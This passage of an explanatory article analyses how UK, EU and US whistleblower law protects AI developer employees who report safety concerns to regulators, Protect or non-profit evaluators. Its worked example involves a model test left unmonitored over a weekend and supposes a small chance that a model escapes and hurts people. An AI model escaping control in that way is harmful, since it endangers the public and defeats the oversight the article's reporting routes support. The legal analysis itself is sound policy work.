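- No prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes her employer is likely to hide or destroy the evidence.
- She has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

A tribunal deciding whether the employee acted reasonably considers who received the information, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing and what the earlier recipients did. "Exceptionally serious" has no statutory definition, according to the government guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, so tribunals decide case by case what meets that standard.

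Each extra condition makes protection less likely. Suppose an employee has a 70 percent chance of passing each test that is in doubt, and the tests are independent. If she tells her employer, only the basic test applies, so her chance of protection is 70 percent. Telling a prescribed person adds tests of remit and truth, which lowers her chance to 34 percent ($0.7^3$). If she tells a non-profit, she must satisfy the basic test, truth, a precondition and overall reasonableness, which lowers it to 24 percent ($0.7^4$). The real drop would be smaller because the tests overlap, and someone with good documents may pass all of them easily.

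### How Protect fits in

Under British law, a legal adviser can work for a non-profit and charge no fee. An employee who calls the charity Protect for legal advice is therefore protected for what she tells it, without having to show that the information is substantially true or that she raised it with her employer first. This lets a non-profit receive confidential information on easier terms than a regulator can.

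The protection depends on the purpose of the conversation. An AI evaluator that judges whether a test was dangerous is giving a technical opinion, even if someone calls it legal advice. Protect could help an employee prepare a general question for an expert, much as Third Opinion does, but sending the expert her confidential documents would be a separate disclosure with its own conditions. If her adviser passed on privileged information without her permission, the adviser would have no whistleblower protection.

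### Prescribed persons and non-disclosure agreements

The British government's *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance* describes a list of more than 60 organizations and individuals, most of which oversee a particular sector. Some could receive part of what an AI developer's employee knows. For example, Ofcom, the communications regulator, is on the list for services regulated under the Online Safety Act.

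The AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate to receive reports about dangerous models because it has the technical knowledge, but it is a research organization within a government department, not a regulator. The update history of *Whistleblowing*, the government's list, shows that new bodies were added on 2 June 2026 but does not name them, and it is unconfirmed whether any of them covers AI safety. If the institute is not on the list, an employee who reports to it must meet the same conditions as one who tells a private evaluator.

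British law already voids any agreement between a worker and her employer that would stop her from making a protected disclosure. Recent reforms mostly concern harassment. According to the government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*, the law has expressly listed sexual harassment among the things a whistleblower can report since 6 April 2026. The Employment Rights Act 2025, which made that change, also provides for voiding agreements that silence workers about harassment or discrimination. Neither change would let an AI developer's employee show an evaluator confidential test results.

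### The monitoring example in Paris and London

Suppose the employee works in Paris and tells a non-profit evaluator about the weekend when a test went unmonitored. She first has to connect the test to a breach of EU law. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so failing to monitor the test may not be a breach by itself. She would have a better case if the company released the model after telling the AI Office that it had monitored all its tests.

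Even if she has a breach to report, she would probably have to meet the conditions for going public. She will find that difficult if the test is over and she has not told an authority. If the company plans another unmonitored test next weekend and she reasonably fears irreversible damage, she could rely on the exception for imminent danger. Telling the AI Office first would be much safer, since the directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities.

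In London she would need to show danger, but not a breach of law. The word "likely" in the statute could be an obstacle. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal read it to mean probable, not merely possible. A 2 percent chance that a model escapes and hurts people would not meet that standard. She could argue that the test was already endangering people, just as drunk driving endangers people even if the driver usually gets home safely. It is uncertain how a tribunal would apply this to AI.

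If the evaluator passes that test, British law treats her better than EU law does. She has already told her manager, which would satisfy one of the preconditions. The tribunal would then have to consider the recipient's identity, and a discreet organization with relevant expertise should look like a more reasonable choice than a newspaper.

### What employees in California gain

An employee in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but AIWI explains that the EU protects people from retaliation only if EU law governs their contracts. She does get a promise of confidentiality and a recipient with expertise and legal powers. The office can enter premises only within the EU, but it can still order a company to hand over information.

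An employee in the United States who reports to Brussels may also face legal risk at home, because neither SB 53 nor the American trade-secret immunity expressly covers reports to a foreign regulator. AIWI suggests she may qualify for the SEC's protection if her information shows that the company misled shareholders, but she would need to follow a separate procedure and get a lawyer's help.

British law offers her even less, because she would normally need a strong employment connection with Britain to bring a claim. A colleague in London who learned about the same test in San Francisco could have protection for reporting it. She might therefore do better to leave the report to that colleague, even though she saw the danger most directly, as long as her job includes sharing the information within the company.

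### Arguments over the tiers

The tiers let a company correct a mistake before its secrets spread. They also discourage an employee from publishing details of a dangerous capability when a regulator could deal with it quietly.

One objection to these laws is that they are too slow for AI, since a company can test and release a model in less than the three months an authority has to reply. The exceptions for imminent danger and exceptionally serious failures exist for such cases, but the employee has to decide whether hers qualifies before any court does. Both systems require only reasonable beliefs about most of the facts, so she does not necessarily lose protection if she makes an honest mistake. But a British tribunal can still find that her choice of recipient was unreasonable, even if her beliefs were reasonable.

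The tiers also depend on there being a competent authority for employees to tell. Staff of general-purpose AI developers now have one in the EU, although AIWI points out that its ability to enforce the law is unproven. Staff in Britain may not have a regulator to tell. The British precondition about hidden evidence partly allows for this, but it doesn't help an employee who cannot show that her employer would hide evidence.

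Companies might reply that a government should fill such a gap by listing a suitable body rather than by making it easier to tell outsiders. Britain could do this easily, since a minister can add a prescribed person by order. But an employee who distrusts the government, or whose concern involves a government contract, would still need a route to an independent expert. Britain's reasonableness test gives her a better chance of protection than a fixed list that leaves out non-profits.
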